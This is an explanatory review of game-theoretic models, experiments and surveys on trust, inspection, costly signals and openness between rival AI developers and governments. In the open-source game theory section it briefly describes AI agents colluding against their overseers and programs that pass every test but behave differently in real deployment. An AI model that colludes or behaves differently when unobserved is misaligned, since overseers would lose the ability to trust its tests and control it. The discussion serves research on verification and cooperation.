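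To see whether such trust would spread, the researchers modelled a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever scores higher, and calculated how common each strategy would become. In prisoner's dilemmas, adding the trust-based strategies increased cooperation at every cost of checking they examined, and the trusting strategy was the most successful when that cost was moderate. In stag hunts without mistakes, the trusting strategy was also fairly common, but it added little or nothing to cooperation. There, tit-for-tat only has to get cooperation started. Unconditional cooperators, who never incur the cost of checking, can then take over.

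Trust-based strategies also increased cooperation in stag hunts when players sometimes made mistakes, and they remained helpful in all three types of game at error rates of up to 10%. This matters if the race to superintelligence really is a trust dilemma, because the second result would then apply, and on its own it might suggest that relaxed monitoring contributes little. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations. A trusting player often misses the accident because it wasn't checking at the time, and cooperation continues. Between developers, an error might be a team exceeding an agreed computing limit without telling its managers, or an inspector misreading a log.

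How far to relax checking also depends on the game. In the study, cutting the checking probability from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in stag hunts and snowdrift games but reduced it in prisoner's dilemmas. Governments that disagree about which game they are in will therefore also disagree about how many inspections they need.

Measuring trust by reduced monitoring separates it from cooperation. Two developers may both keep to a limit, but if one inspects its partner weekly and the other twice a year, only the second trusts its partner in this sense. However, a developer may also check rarely because checks are too expensive or because it doesn't care about the result, like the unconditional cooperators who would check nobody. A better sign of trust is a fall in checking after a period of good conduct while the cost of a check stays the same. Experimenters can fix that cost in a laboratory,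 but elsewhere it tends to change with technology and access.

### When nobody can afford to check

*Trust or Check?* applies the same idea to users of AI and the companies that develop it. Developers choose between safe systems, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Users can adopt a system without question, refuse it, check it every time, or check less often after several good results. They can also give up on a developer after several bad results and look again only occasionally.

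Three outcomes can last:

- Users refuse the technology and developers make unsafe systems. This is stable if unsafe systems harm their users.
- Users adopt unsafe systems. This is stable if even unsafe systems do users some good and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe systems. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety.

The trust-based strategies affect which of the three outcomes a population reaches, but they do not add a fourth. In one set of calculations, a safe system was worth 4 to its user in each round. Safety cost developers 0.5 and the penalty was only 0.1, so the penalty alone could not make them build safe systems. When checking cost little, users who withdrew after bad results became common, and developers moved to safe systems despite the small penalty. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles.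 At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of this, and users then abandoned the technology.

Simulated users and developers who learned by trial and error followed a similar pattern but tolerated higher costs. Safe development largely survived at a checking cost of 1 and disappeared at 2. When the learners experimented more often, 56% of developers still made safe systems at a cost of 2, because a few users always happened to be checking, which protected the users who weren't.

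Only part of this applies to rival developers or states. A user who loses faith in a developer stops using its product, which costs the developer money but makes nobody less safe, whereas a developer that loses faith in a rival is likely to go back to racing, which puts both at risk. The role of inspection costs should still carry over. If inspections are so expensive that parties skip them, each side has more to gain from cheating, and an agreement without heavy penalties may fail even though everyone complied at the start. *Trust or Check?* is weaker on betrayal because each developer in it is either safe or unsafe for the whole game, which rules out a developer that behaves well for years in order to cheat at the decisive moment.

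### Too few rounds to learn from

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* does include such a traitor, but fixes the rules by which players trust. The threshold of 3 and the checking probability stay the same however often players meet a cheat, whereas a government that had been cheated would probably ask for a longer record next time. The trusting player also never trusts again after catching a defection. The researchers note that a chance to rebuild trust might increase cooperation in the long run or give exploiters a second opportunity. AI rivals would need to decide whether and how trust could be rebuilt, because a false alarm that ended it for good could be as damaging as real cheating.

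The number of rounds is a harder problem for AI. Askell and colleagues regard their one-round game as too pessimistic, since real companies meet repeatedly and have reputations to protect. But they add that very rapid or discontinuous progress could bring the contest closer to a single round, because one company might gain so large a lead that the others could no longer punish it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the trust threshold was 0.11 with ten expected rounds and 0.67 with two. With one and a half it would be 1, meaning each company would need to be certain that the other would cooperate.

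Gradual trust also takes time to build and test. If each round is a three-month training run, the trusting strategy requires nine months of inspected good conduct before it relaxes its inspections. If the partner starts cheating at that point, catching it takes another year on average. Two developers who expect one of them to win within a year could not use this strategy.

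## Theories of when openness about goals builds trust

Developers that have no time to build up a record of good conduct could try telling each other that they want mutual restraint. But as with statements of trust, an exploiter has as much reason to say this as an honest developer does.

### Why a bare promise carries little information

Promises of this kind are *cheap talk*. *Signaling Games* (2007), a reference article, defines a cheap-talk game as one in which the players' preferences do not depend directly on the signals. Suppose developer B thinks it equally likely that developer A would honestly match a pause and that A would use the pause to pull ahead. A announces that it will match. An honest A would certainly make this announcement, and so would an exploiter, because the words are free and a pause by B helps it. By Bayes' rule, B's new estimate that A is honest is

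(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is what it was before. The extreme case is a *babbling equilibrium*, in which what the sender says has nothing to do with its type and what the receiver does has nothing to do with the message. Silence can be more informative than the promise. If every honest developer is willing to state good intentions, one that refuses is probably not honest.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that a company's ethical principles can be an honest statement of what the people who wrote them intend and still be useless as a signal of what the company will do. Those people may not control the budget, or may leave.

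A statement about goals can be informative if other people act on it at some expense. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders who negotiate over cooperation while firms watch. Firms that expect cooperation make costly changes to prepare for it. A leader who means to defect is unwilling to mislead them into changes that will turn out to be futile, so a leader who announces cooperation probably means it. Something similar might happen if an AI company's chief executive announced a six-month pause and the company's investors and suppliers changed their plans in response. The mechanism depends on the speaker caring about those third parties, and in the model, imperfect markets can prevent leaders from fully revealing what they want.

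### Kydd's reassurance model

Actions may reassure others when statements do not. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models states that try to reassure each other through costly signals, which are acts that reveal a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

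Suppose A can hand control of a fifth of its chips to a neutral party for the length of the pause. If A is honest, it loses only 1 by doing this, because it had no plans to train a large model on them. If A plans to defect, it loses 5, because it needs those chips for its secret training run. Either type gains 3 from being believed.

| | Honest developer | Developer planning to defect |
|---|---|---|
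| Value of being believed | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of handing over the chips | 1 | 5 |
| Net gain from the act | 2 | −2 |

Only the honest developer hands over its chips. B should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that A is honest from 0.5 to 1 if it sees A hand over its chips, and lower it to 0 if A does not.

This works because the act costs the two types different amounts. If A instead gave away money, which costs both types the same, B would learn nothing, because both types would give away 2 and neither would give away 4. The act separates the two types only if being believed is worth more than the act costs the honest developer and less than it costs the exploiter.

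This separation can fail in several ways. The most worrying for AI is an exploiter that gains more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal. If B's pause would let A win the whole race, being believed might be worth 6 to a dishonest A, which would then willingly give up 5 to send the signal. The temptation to fake a signal grows with the prize. If a fifth of exploiters are in this position, seeing the signal raises B's estimate from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83. But if B had started at 0.2, the same signal would raise its estimate only to about 0.56, still below the trust threshold of two thirds in the earlier example. So an imperfect signal may be enough between developers who already half trust each other but not between those who hardly do.

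B may also misread what A does. If B notices a handover 80% of the time, and thinks it has seen one 10% of the time when none took place, then seeing a handover raises B's estimate from 0.5 to 0.89. Seeing none lowers it to 0.18, even though A may have made one. If B noticed only 40% of handovers, making one would raise A's chance of being believed by 30 percentage points. That is worth 0.9 to A, less than the cost of 1, so even an honest developer would not make the handover. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses conflict over time and finds that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models signals between successive generations of players and finds that even a small chance of a private signal becoming public makes it a matter of public reputation,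 which can lock the two sides into peace or conflict.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that models of reassurance understate how hard it is. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to cooperate until it no longer needs to, whatever its goals. Observers in the United States faced this problem with China in the early 2000s, since a hostile China would also have cooperated to keep growing. Similarly, an AI developer's support for a pause while it is behind is weak evidence of what it would do with a lead.

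Yoder also notes that most signals of peaceful intent harm honest states too, because they leave the sender exposed to third parties. If a third developer were racing, an honest A that handed over a fifth of its chips might be worse off by 3.5 instead of 1. Neither an honest nor a dishonest A would then send the signal, so B could not tell them apart. Even when A does send a signal, B may not know why. A developer that delays a model might be worried about safety or short of computing power, and in either case it will want its rival to believe that the reason is safety. Yoder concludes that signalling good intentions is systematically harder than signalling a readiness to fight, but not that it is impossible.

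### Costly signals for AI

*Decoding Intentions*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory to AI. It defines a costly signal slightly differently from Kydd, as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. It describes four kinds:

- *Tying hands* means making a commitment in front of an audience that may punish the sender for breaking it. A developer might publicly promise to test its models. This costs an honest developer nothing, and costs a dishonest one something only if the audience notices and cares. Yoder doubts that audiences do this reliably, since a public that is hostile to the rival is unlikely to punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to it.
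- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing AI.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
- *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. The examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand.

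These categories mostly describe when the sender of a signal bears a loss, whereas Kydd's argument depends on which type of sender loses more. A test facility may be a weak signal even if it is expensive, because an exploiter can use it to make better products. Interpretable models have the same weakness, because an exploiter can also recover the money it spends on them. Chip accounting could be a stronger signal even if it is inexpensive, because a developer with a secret training run has to deceive the system every time chips are accounted for. A developer choosing among signals would do better to judge each by how much an exploiter would lose by sending it than by its total cost.

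CSET concludes that costly signals are valuable for stability but easy to misjudge. Companies may calculate costs differently from governments, and a signal may offend partners it was not meant for. Openness meant as a signal can also conflict with privacy and security. CSET finds that a commitment can be more credible when a government and its companies send compatible messages. It recommends that officials include costly signals in simulated crises and in dialogues with competitor nations, so that each side learns how the other interprets them.

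Rosenstock starts from a simpler model, in which signals have no meaning at first. A sender sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who guesses the result. Both get a reward if the guess is right. Players who happen to link messages to outcomes in matching ways do better, and others copy them until the whole population uses one code. Deception becomes possible once senders can profit from a wrong guess, but it depends on most other senders being honest, because receivers stop paying attention to the messages if too many senders are not.

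Signals are more reliable when they are hard to fake or take a lot of effort or resources to send, and Rosenstock argues that these two properties are much the same. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fit, because an unfit gazelle can't do it. Bright colours warn predators that a frog is poisonous, but some harmless frogs have evolved them too. A company's ethical principles are more like the colours, because they are easier to fake. Earlier modelling by Rosenstock and O'Connor suggests that either property can help cooperation to evolve, but only if the same players meet often enough and some are willing to risk being exploited at the start.

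A signal can also lose its meaning because people reward it. If governments gave contracts to the developers with the longest safety reports, developers would write longer reports. More disclosure is not always better, since a developer can mislead people by publishing a great deal of true information and leaving out the tests that went badly. For AI, Rosenstock advises against relying only on punishment, which leads companies to look for loopholes, and against trying directly to give companies better values, which is "basically impossible". The best approach is to set demands that a self-interested company can meet most easily by behaving well. For rival developers, that might mean asking how much computing power each safety team used last quarter instead of whether safety is a priority, though companies would soon start relabelling other work as safety.

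### What a developer can be open about

A developer can publish its source code and keep its plans secret, or do the reverse. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separates several kinds of openness and expects them to have quite different effects on a race to build very advanced AI.

Openness about science and source code narrows the gap between competitors, since everyone can use the same methods. That leaves the leader less room to pause for safety work or to use safety measures that make its system slower. Such openness could in principle reassure rivals by committing the developer to share the benefits of AI, but Bostrom points out that a policy the developer can reverse later is not a credible commitment.

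Sharing safety methods seems "unambiguously good" to him, as long as it does not give away too much else. It lets outsiders find mistakes, and developers may be more prone to fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race.

Bostrom generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance. He expects it to help projects whose goals appeal to many people, and thinks it might build trust and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. He reasons that a developer has less need to take risks to win if it would still gain from a rival's success. He suggests that developers hold stock in each other, run joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, and endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good. A neutral third party could monitor progress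 and help settle disputes.

This argument is plausible, but Bostrom calls his analysis tentative, and it does not explain how a rival would know that the published goals are the real ones. A developer can endorse the common good without intending to pursue it. Owning stock in a rival, however, gives a developer a share of the rival's profits whether or not it believes what the rival says, so stockholding is closer to assurance than to trust.

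Plans are easier to check than goals. A rival can check by a certain date whether a developer kept a plan to stop training at an agreed size or to let outsiders test a model in March, but there is no date by which it could show that a commitment to "benefit humanity" was false. Publishing plans therefore makes a developer more predictable and lets it build a track record. However, a rival that wants to exploit the developer can also use those plans to learn exactly when the developer will pause.

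### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that openness about capabilities can increase risk. Each team in its model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first advanced AI. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

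For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In a model of an AI race, teams are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would make the difference. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, meaning that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 takes only 20% of the possible precautions, while one that is ahead by 1 or more takes them all. When each team knows only its own capability, the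 weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win.

Total ignorance is unrealistic today, because developers routinely test their own models and publish many of the results. The last two columns are therefore the useful comparison, and publicity can either raise or lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, publicity lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because even a modest lead makes the leader feel safe.

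Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model luck also matters, and a *decisiveness* parameter sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. They found that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. They also cite the American atomic bomb project as a case in which ignorance increased the danger. American leaders did not know how close Germany was to a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American project if he had known that Germany would fail. Whether developers should reveal their capabilities therefore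 depends partly on whether a lead of a few months would settle the AI race.

The table also bears on openness about goals. Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every case where there is any risk. If two developers with a maximum capability of 2 move from private information and an enmity of 1 to full disclosure and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 33% to 23%. If they disclosed their capabilities but their enmity stayed at 1, it would rise to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, and they note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder this. But enmity in the model is a fixed number that everyone knows, so the model doesn't cover how a developer could convince a rival that its victory would be tolerable, which is the cheap talk problem again. It also leaves out agreements, which may be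 impossible to monitor unless the parties disclose something about their capabilities.

### Reading the other side's decision procedure

Signals matter because nobody can observe a rival's intentions directly. *Open-source game theory* studies what would happen if they could. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can make cooperation stable in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary players would always do better to defect.

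The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players use CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other's CliqueBot would then defect too. However, CliqueBot also defects against a cooperative program that differs from it by a single character.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this problem. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so other programs can't exploit it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both copies will find it and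 cooperate, so P will be true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional claim. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

In this setting, at least, requiring proof of good conduct leads to more cooperation than cooperating until there is proof of bad conduct. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects. They also proved that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs swaps the moves they play. It follows that two CupodBots defect against each other whenever two DupocBots with the same search limit cooperate, because mutual defection becomes the self-fulfilling conclusion.

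All of this assumes that each program can read the other completely. The main novelty for questions of trust is *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only probabilities about which program it faces. A modified DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the programs that would provably cooperate, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, with higher thresholds being more cautious. Given a 70% chance of a cooperator and a 30% chance of a cheat that looks the same, it cooperates at a threshold of 0.6 and defects at 0.8. Unlike the original, it can misjudge the other program. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that was stable and the amount that emerged as successful programs spread. They regard this as a danger because they are concerned about AI agents colluding against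 the people overseeing them, but developers who want to restrain each other would welcome the same effect.

They also proved when transparency does not help. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks identical to the other side but makes any move the player chooses. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in which each settles on one program are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This holds however much else they reveal. Testing a program from outside has this weakness, because the program can behave well on every test and differently when it detects the real situation.

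Company bylaws and government constitutions can count as programs in this theory, but they differ greatly from DupocBot. Bylaws specify who votes on a pause, not how they will vote. A board can amend them after a rival has read them, and a government may reinterpret its constitution. Published model specifications describe how a developer wants its AI models to behave, not how the company will treat its rivals. Above all, a company can start a secret training run without changing any public document, which is a clear case of an undetectable deviation. A charter alone, however detailed, would therefore not change the game between two such companies.

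Two developers could make some of their commitments resemble programs by putting their chips under software that stops any training run above an agreed size. Each would need to be able to read that software and confirm that it was running on all of the other's chips. It would be hard to confirm that no chips had been left out, and a developer might not be able to grant that much access without exposing its secrets.

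### Shared values or openly stated differences

None of these theories requires rivals to have the same values. Kydd's security seekers may disagree about almost everything, as long as each would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the race model, the relevant factor is how bad each team would find the other's success.

Yoder argues, however, that reassurance is possible only while each side thinks the other's goals might be largely compatible with its own. Once openness has shown both sides that they want different things, they are bargaining, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants in order to get a better deal. A government that says it will never accept limits on military AI may mean it, or may be exaggerating to win concessions.

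But bargainers also have a reason to be honest about their priorities. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) draws on work showing that costless talk can carry information when several issues are at stake, even where it would carry none about a single issue. Suppose two parties, A and B, are bargaining over strict shared testing and a larger allowance of chips. A values testing at 6 and chips at 2, and B values them the other way around. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 4. If A gets its way on testing and B on chips, each gets 6. If A claimed to care more about chips, it might get its way on chips instead, which is worth only 2 to it. A's statement that testing matters more to it is therefore believable in a way that "we care deeply about safety" is not, because it weakens A's claim to chips.

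*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a state that is behind in a technology race agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without common values or an outside enforcer. But when technological dominance brings large rewards, the two states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. Rapid progress by either side could therefore undo the bargain, even if both had been honest about their goals.

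## Experiments and surveys that measure trust

A modeller can assign a developer any level of trust, but measuring how much real people trust others is harder. Economists mostly infer trust from how much money a person will hand to a stranger who could keep it, while survey researchers ask people about it.

### The trust game

The best-known experiment of this kind is the *trust game*, or investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the study, describes how it works:

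1. Two strangers receive $10 each.
2. One of them, the sender, decides how much of the $10 to pass to the other, the receiver.
3. The experimenter triples that sum.
4. The receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to return, and the game ends.

Neither the players nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice, so nobody could build a reputation or fear punishment. If both players cared only about their own money, the receiver would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and five sent all $10. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66 (Cox 2004, *How to identify trust and reciprocity*). Receivers returned about 30% of the tripled money, slightly less than the third that senders needed to break even. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, however, twelve returned $1 or nothing, and another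 twelve returned more than their partners had sent.

Berg and colleagues then gave 28 new pairs a summary of what the first group had done. The new senders sent $5.36 on average, hardly more than before, but receivers returned more, $6.46 on average. The statistical evidence for the increase in returns is weak. If the increase is real, the summary affected receivers' behavior more than it affected senders' trust in them.

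### Separating trust from generosity and appetite for risk

In the trust game, a cooperative act counts as trust whatever the reason for it. A sender may pass on $5 because she expects a profit, is generous, or enjoys a gamble. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* finds the same flaw in most economic work on trust.

Cox tried to separate trust from generosity by having other students play a version in which the receiver could not return anything. Senders passed on $5.97 on average in the ordinary game and $3.63 in this one. Only the difference of $2.34 is evidence of trust, so senders would have passed on about 60% of the money without any trust. The same comparison would help in judging whether an AI developer trusts a rival. If the developer shares safety findings with the rival, but shares just as much with universities that have nothing to give back, the sharing is little evidence of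 trust.

Cox used a third game to find out why receivers return money. Receivers gave back $4.94 on average when a sender had chosen to trust them, but only $2.06 when they had the same sums to divide and no sender had made a choice. He concluded that some receivers were repaying the sender's trust. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated all three games online with people in the United States. They replicated the result for senders but not the one for receivers. So it is fairly well established that senders act partly on trust, but less clear that being trusted makes receivers more generous.

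Subtracting the amount sent in one game from the amount sent in the other assumes that people see the two games in the same way, apart from the chance of a return. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they perceived each game and found that perceptions of the same game differed widely and depended on which game people had played first. A referee of Cox's paper suggested that a sender might also hold money back in the ordinary game because she would feel betrayed if her partner kept everything. In that case, the subtraction understates trust.

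Even without generosity, the amount sent reflects appetite for risk as well as trust. Suppose two senders both think there is an even chance that the receiver will share. One dislikes risk and sends $2, while the other likes it and sends $8. They have the same trust in Kydd's sense, but the second scores four times as high in the game. Sending can't be only a calculated gamble, though, because senders lose money on average in many studies, as Ashraf et al. (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*. Asking senders what they think the odds are separates belief from appetite for risk more directly.

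The amounts sent also depend on the experimental procedure. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent varied significantly with whether payment was random and whether the partner was simulated. In a smaller analysis of 84 experiments, Mislin and Johnson (2023), in *Cultures of kindness*, attributed about 40% of the variation in trust to changes in procedure. A difference in the amounts sent in two countries may therefore reflect how the experiments were run.

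### Paying to see what the partner did

If trust means reduced monitoring, experimenters can measure it by charging people for information. Goeschl and Jarke (2014) did this in *Trust, but verify?* with 152 people, mostly students, at the University of Heidelberg, who played in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round, the truster could invest or take a safe option that gave both players 15 tokens. If she invested, her partner could share, which gave her 30 tokens and him 25, or keep the money, which gave her 5 and him 50. In a single round, investing earned her more on average than the safe option if the chance of sharing was above 40%.

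Some trusters saw automatically what their partners had done. Others found out only if they asked, which was either free or cost 5 tokens, a third of what a truster gained when her partner shared. Partners never learned whether the truster had checked.

| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks cost 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Rounds in which the truster invested | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
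| Investments that the truster checked | does not apply | 100% | 46.9% |
| Joint payoff per round, after fees | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

The fee changed how often people checked but did not reduce investment. The small differences in the second row are not statistically significant. Most trusters who faced the fee paid to check in the first round, but after the fifth round most investments went unchecked. Trusters checked less only if their early checks had shown the partner sharing. This pattern closely resembles the trusting strategy in the reduced-monitoring model.

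The strategy's weakness also appeared in the second half of the game, when many partners, correctly expecting fewer checks as the game went on, began to cheat. Over the last six rounds, trusters who had to pay for checks received 39% of the joint payoff, compared with about 45% in the other two groups. They had not expected the cheating, and on average they rated their partners as no less reliable than trusters with free information rated theirs.

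Paid checking captures behavior that a count of cooperative acts misses. Trusters invested about equally often with and without a fee, but those who had to pay to check left more than half of their investments unchecked. Goeschl and Jarke also asked trusters in each round how likely their partner was to share. Confidence in the partner was more closely related to unchecked investments than to checked ones, as expected if leaving an investment unchecked reflects trust.

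The measure still partly reflects appetite for risk, since people who disliked risk or betrayal left fewer investments unchecked. When checks were free, trusters checked every investment, so a measure based on reduced checking would show no trust in that group, even though it invested 69% of the time. Participants also knew when the game would end. A check is useful only if the truster can act on the result in a later round, so checking becomes less useful as the end approaches and has no use in round 12. Some of the decline in checking would probably have happened even if trust had not grown. An experiment with a random ending would reduce this problem.

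In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) let each of 37 participants keep €6 or invest it with a partner, who would receive €24 and either return half or keep it all. Before choosing, the participant could look at up to 25 of the partner's past decisions, one at a time, either for free or at 5 cents each. In some cases the researchers told the participant that the partner would find out how many decisions the participant had looked at. The partners were in fact computer-generated.

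People looked at fewer decisions when they had to pay. Even when looking was free, they looked at fewer if the partner would find out, and the most common belief was that looking more would make the partner less likely to share. A developer might similarly inspect a rival less than it wants to, for fear of offending it. An agreement that fixed the number of inspections in advance could prevent the offence, but outsiders could then no longer treat the number as a sign of trust, because neither side would be choosing it.

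A simple model fitted the data best: people keep looking until their uncertainty falls to a level they can tolerate. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a partner shares. If she looks at eight decisions and the partner shared every time, or never, the standard deviation of her estimate falls to 0.09. If the partner shared four times, it is still 0.15. Someone who can tolerate 0.1 would stop in the first case and continue in the second. In the experiment, people did look about as often at partners who always shared as at partners who never did, with a median difference of 0.4 looks.

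When someone checks a partner less, they have therefore reached a conclusion about the partner, but that conclusion may be that the partner cheats. Less checking counts as trust only if they also continue to depend on the partner. For example, a government that stops inspecting a rival probably trusts it if the government keeps its own training runs paused, but probably doesn't if it restarts them.

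### Promises, records and audits

In theory, cheap talk (messages that are free to send) should carry little information. Bracht and Feltovich tested it alongside records of past conduct. According to Goeschl and Jarke, trusters in the experiment dealt with each partner only once. Beforehand, they received a message from the partner, information about how he had treated his last partner, or both. Cooperation was high when trusters could see the partner's past conduct.

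*Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, found that trust depended far more on how often the partner returned it than on any other factor studied. People can also rely on a partner's record with others. Goeschl and Jarke describe an experiment by Bohnet and Huck in which people met a new partner each time but could see how that partner had treated others, and did essentially as well as people in fixed pairs. This suggests that an AI developer's conduct towards customers, regulators or smaller competitors could help a rival decide whether to depend on it, at least if the incentives were similar.

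In one experiment, Burnham and colleagues introduced each participant's partner as either a "friend" or a "foe". Behaviour in the two groups converged as people gained experience of their partners. This is mildly encouraging for rivals, although an experimenter's label is a much weaker influence on behaviour than years of competition.

Evidence from a workplace helps to separate trustworthiness from assurance. Nagin and colleagues varied the chance that a company would audit the sales figures of its call-centre employees. According to Goeschl and Jarke's summary, employees generally cheated when they stood to gain from it, but a significant share did not become less honest when audits became rarer. The two groups look alike while audits are frequent. An employer can audit less for a while to tell them apart, because some false sales figures do little harm. Governments could hardly run the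 same test on a limit on dangerous AI. They could relax inspections of a minor rule instead, but a developer that planned to cheat on the major rule would have a strong reason to obey the minor one.

The effect of enforcement can also depend on trust. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, that used games in which people could contribute to a common fund. The option to punish raised cooperation more in high-trust societies than in low-trust ones, possibly because people in high-trust societies count on others both to contribute and to punish those who don't. Sanctions on a state that broke an AI agreement would likewise depend on other states being willing to impose them despite the harm to themselves, and a state that doubts this willingness has less assurance than the treaty's terms suggest.

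### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory experiments can. Questions about trust in named countries are more relevant to AI agreements than the general question of whether most people can be trusted, but they also have faults. In *Trust in international relations, public diplomacy and soft power*, a review for the British Council, Wrighton (2022) found that surveys and indices from outside academia now dominate the measurement of trust between countries. Many of them use opaque methods, treat trust as something a person either has or lacks, and ignore differences in where trust comes from. They also mix trust with attractiveness, so someone who likes a country's films or universities may raise its score without being willing to depend on its government. Most measure trust at a single point in time, which makes it hard to connect a change in trust with anything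 a government did.

The same problems affect questions about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in multiple countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. A person might distrust China because she thinks its regulators lack skill, expects them to favour Chinese companies, or dislikes its government in general. Only some of these reasons bear on whether China would keep an agreement to limit training runs. A government can also regulate chatbots well at home and cheat on a treaty, or the reverse.

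Public opinion affects an agreement mainly by limiting what governments can sign. Whether a pause holds would depend on the beliefs of officials and company executives. Based on the earlier formula for compliance, a survey could ask them how likely the rival is to keep to a six-month pause with inspections in place, and how likely it would be to do so if inspections stopped and everyone knew it. The second answer would be close to trust in Kydd's sense, and the gap between the two would show how much the respondent relies on inspections. The survey would need to be anonymous because respondents would have reasons to distort their answers, especially if a rival might read them.

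### Language models in place of people

Officials are hard to recruit for experiments, and some researchers have used language models as stand-ins. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), models played a user, a developer and a regulator. The user chose whether to adopt an AI system, the developer whether to make it safe, and the regulator whether to enforce the rules. All three players in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now long out of date. The players could not communicate and played either one round or ten.

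In single-round games, the two models produced opposite results when users could make their trust conditional on the regulator's reputation, compared with when they had no information about the regulator. With GPT-4o, conditional trust led to more adoption, safer development and stricter enforcement. With Mistral Large, it led users to refuse the technology, developers to cut corners and regulators to let them. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral players fell and then recovered.

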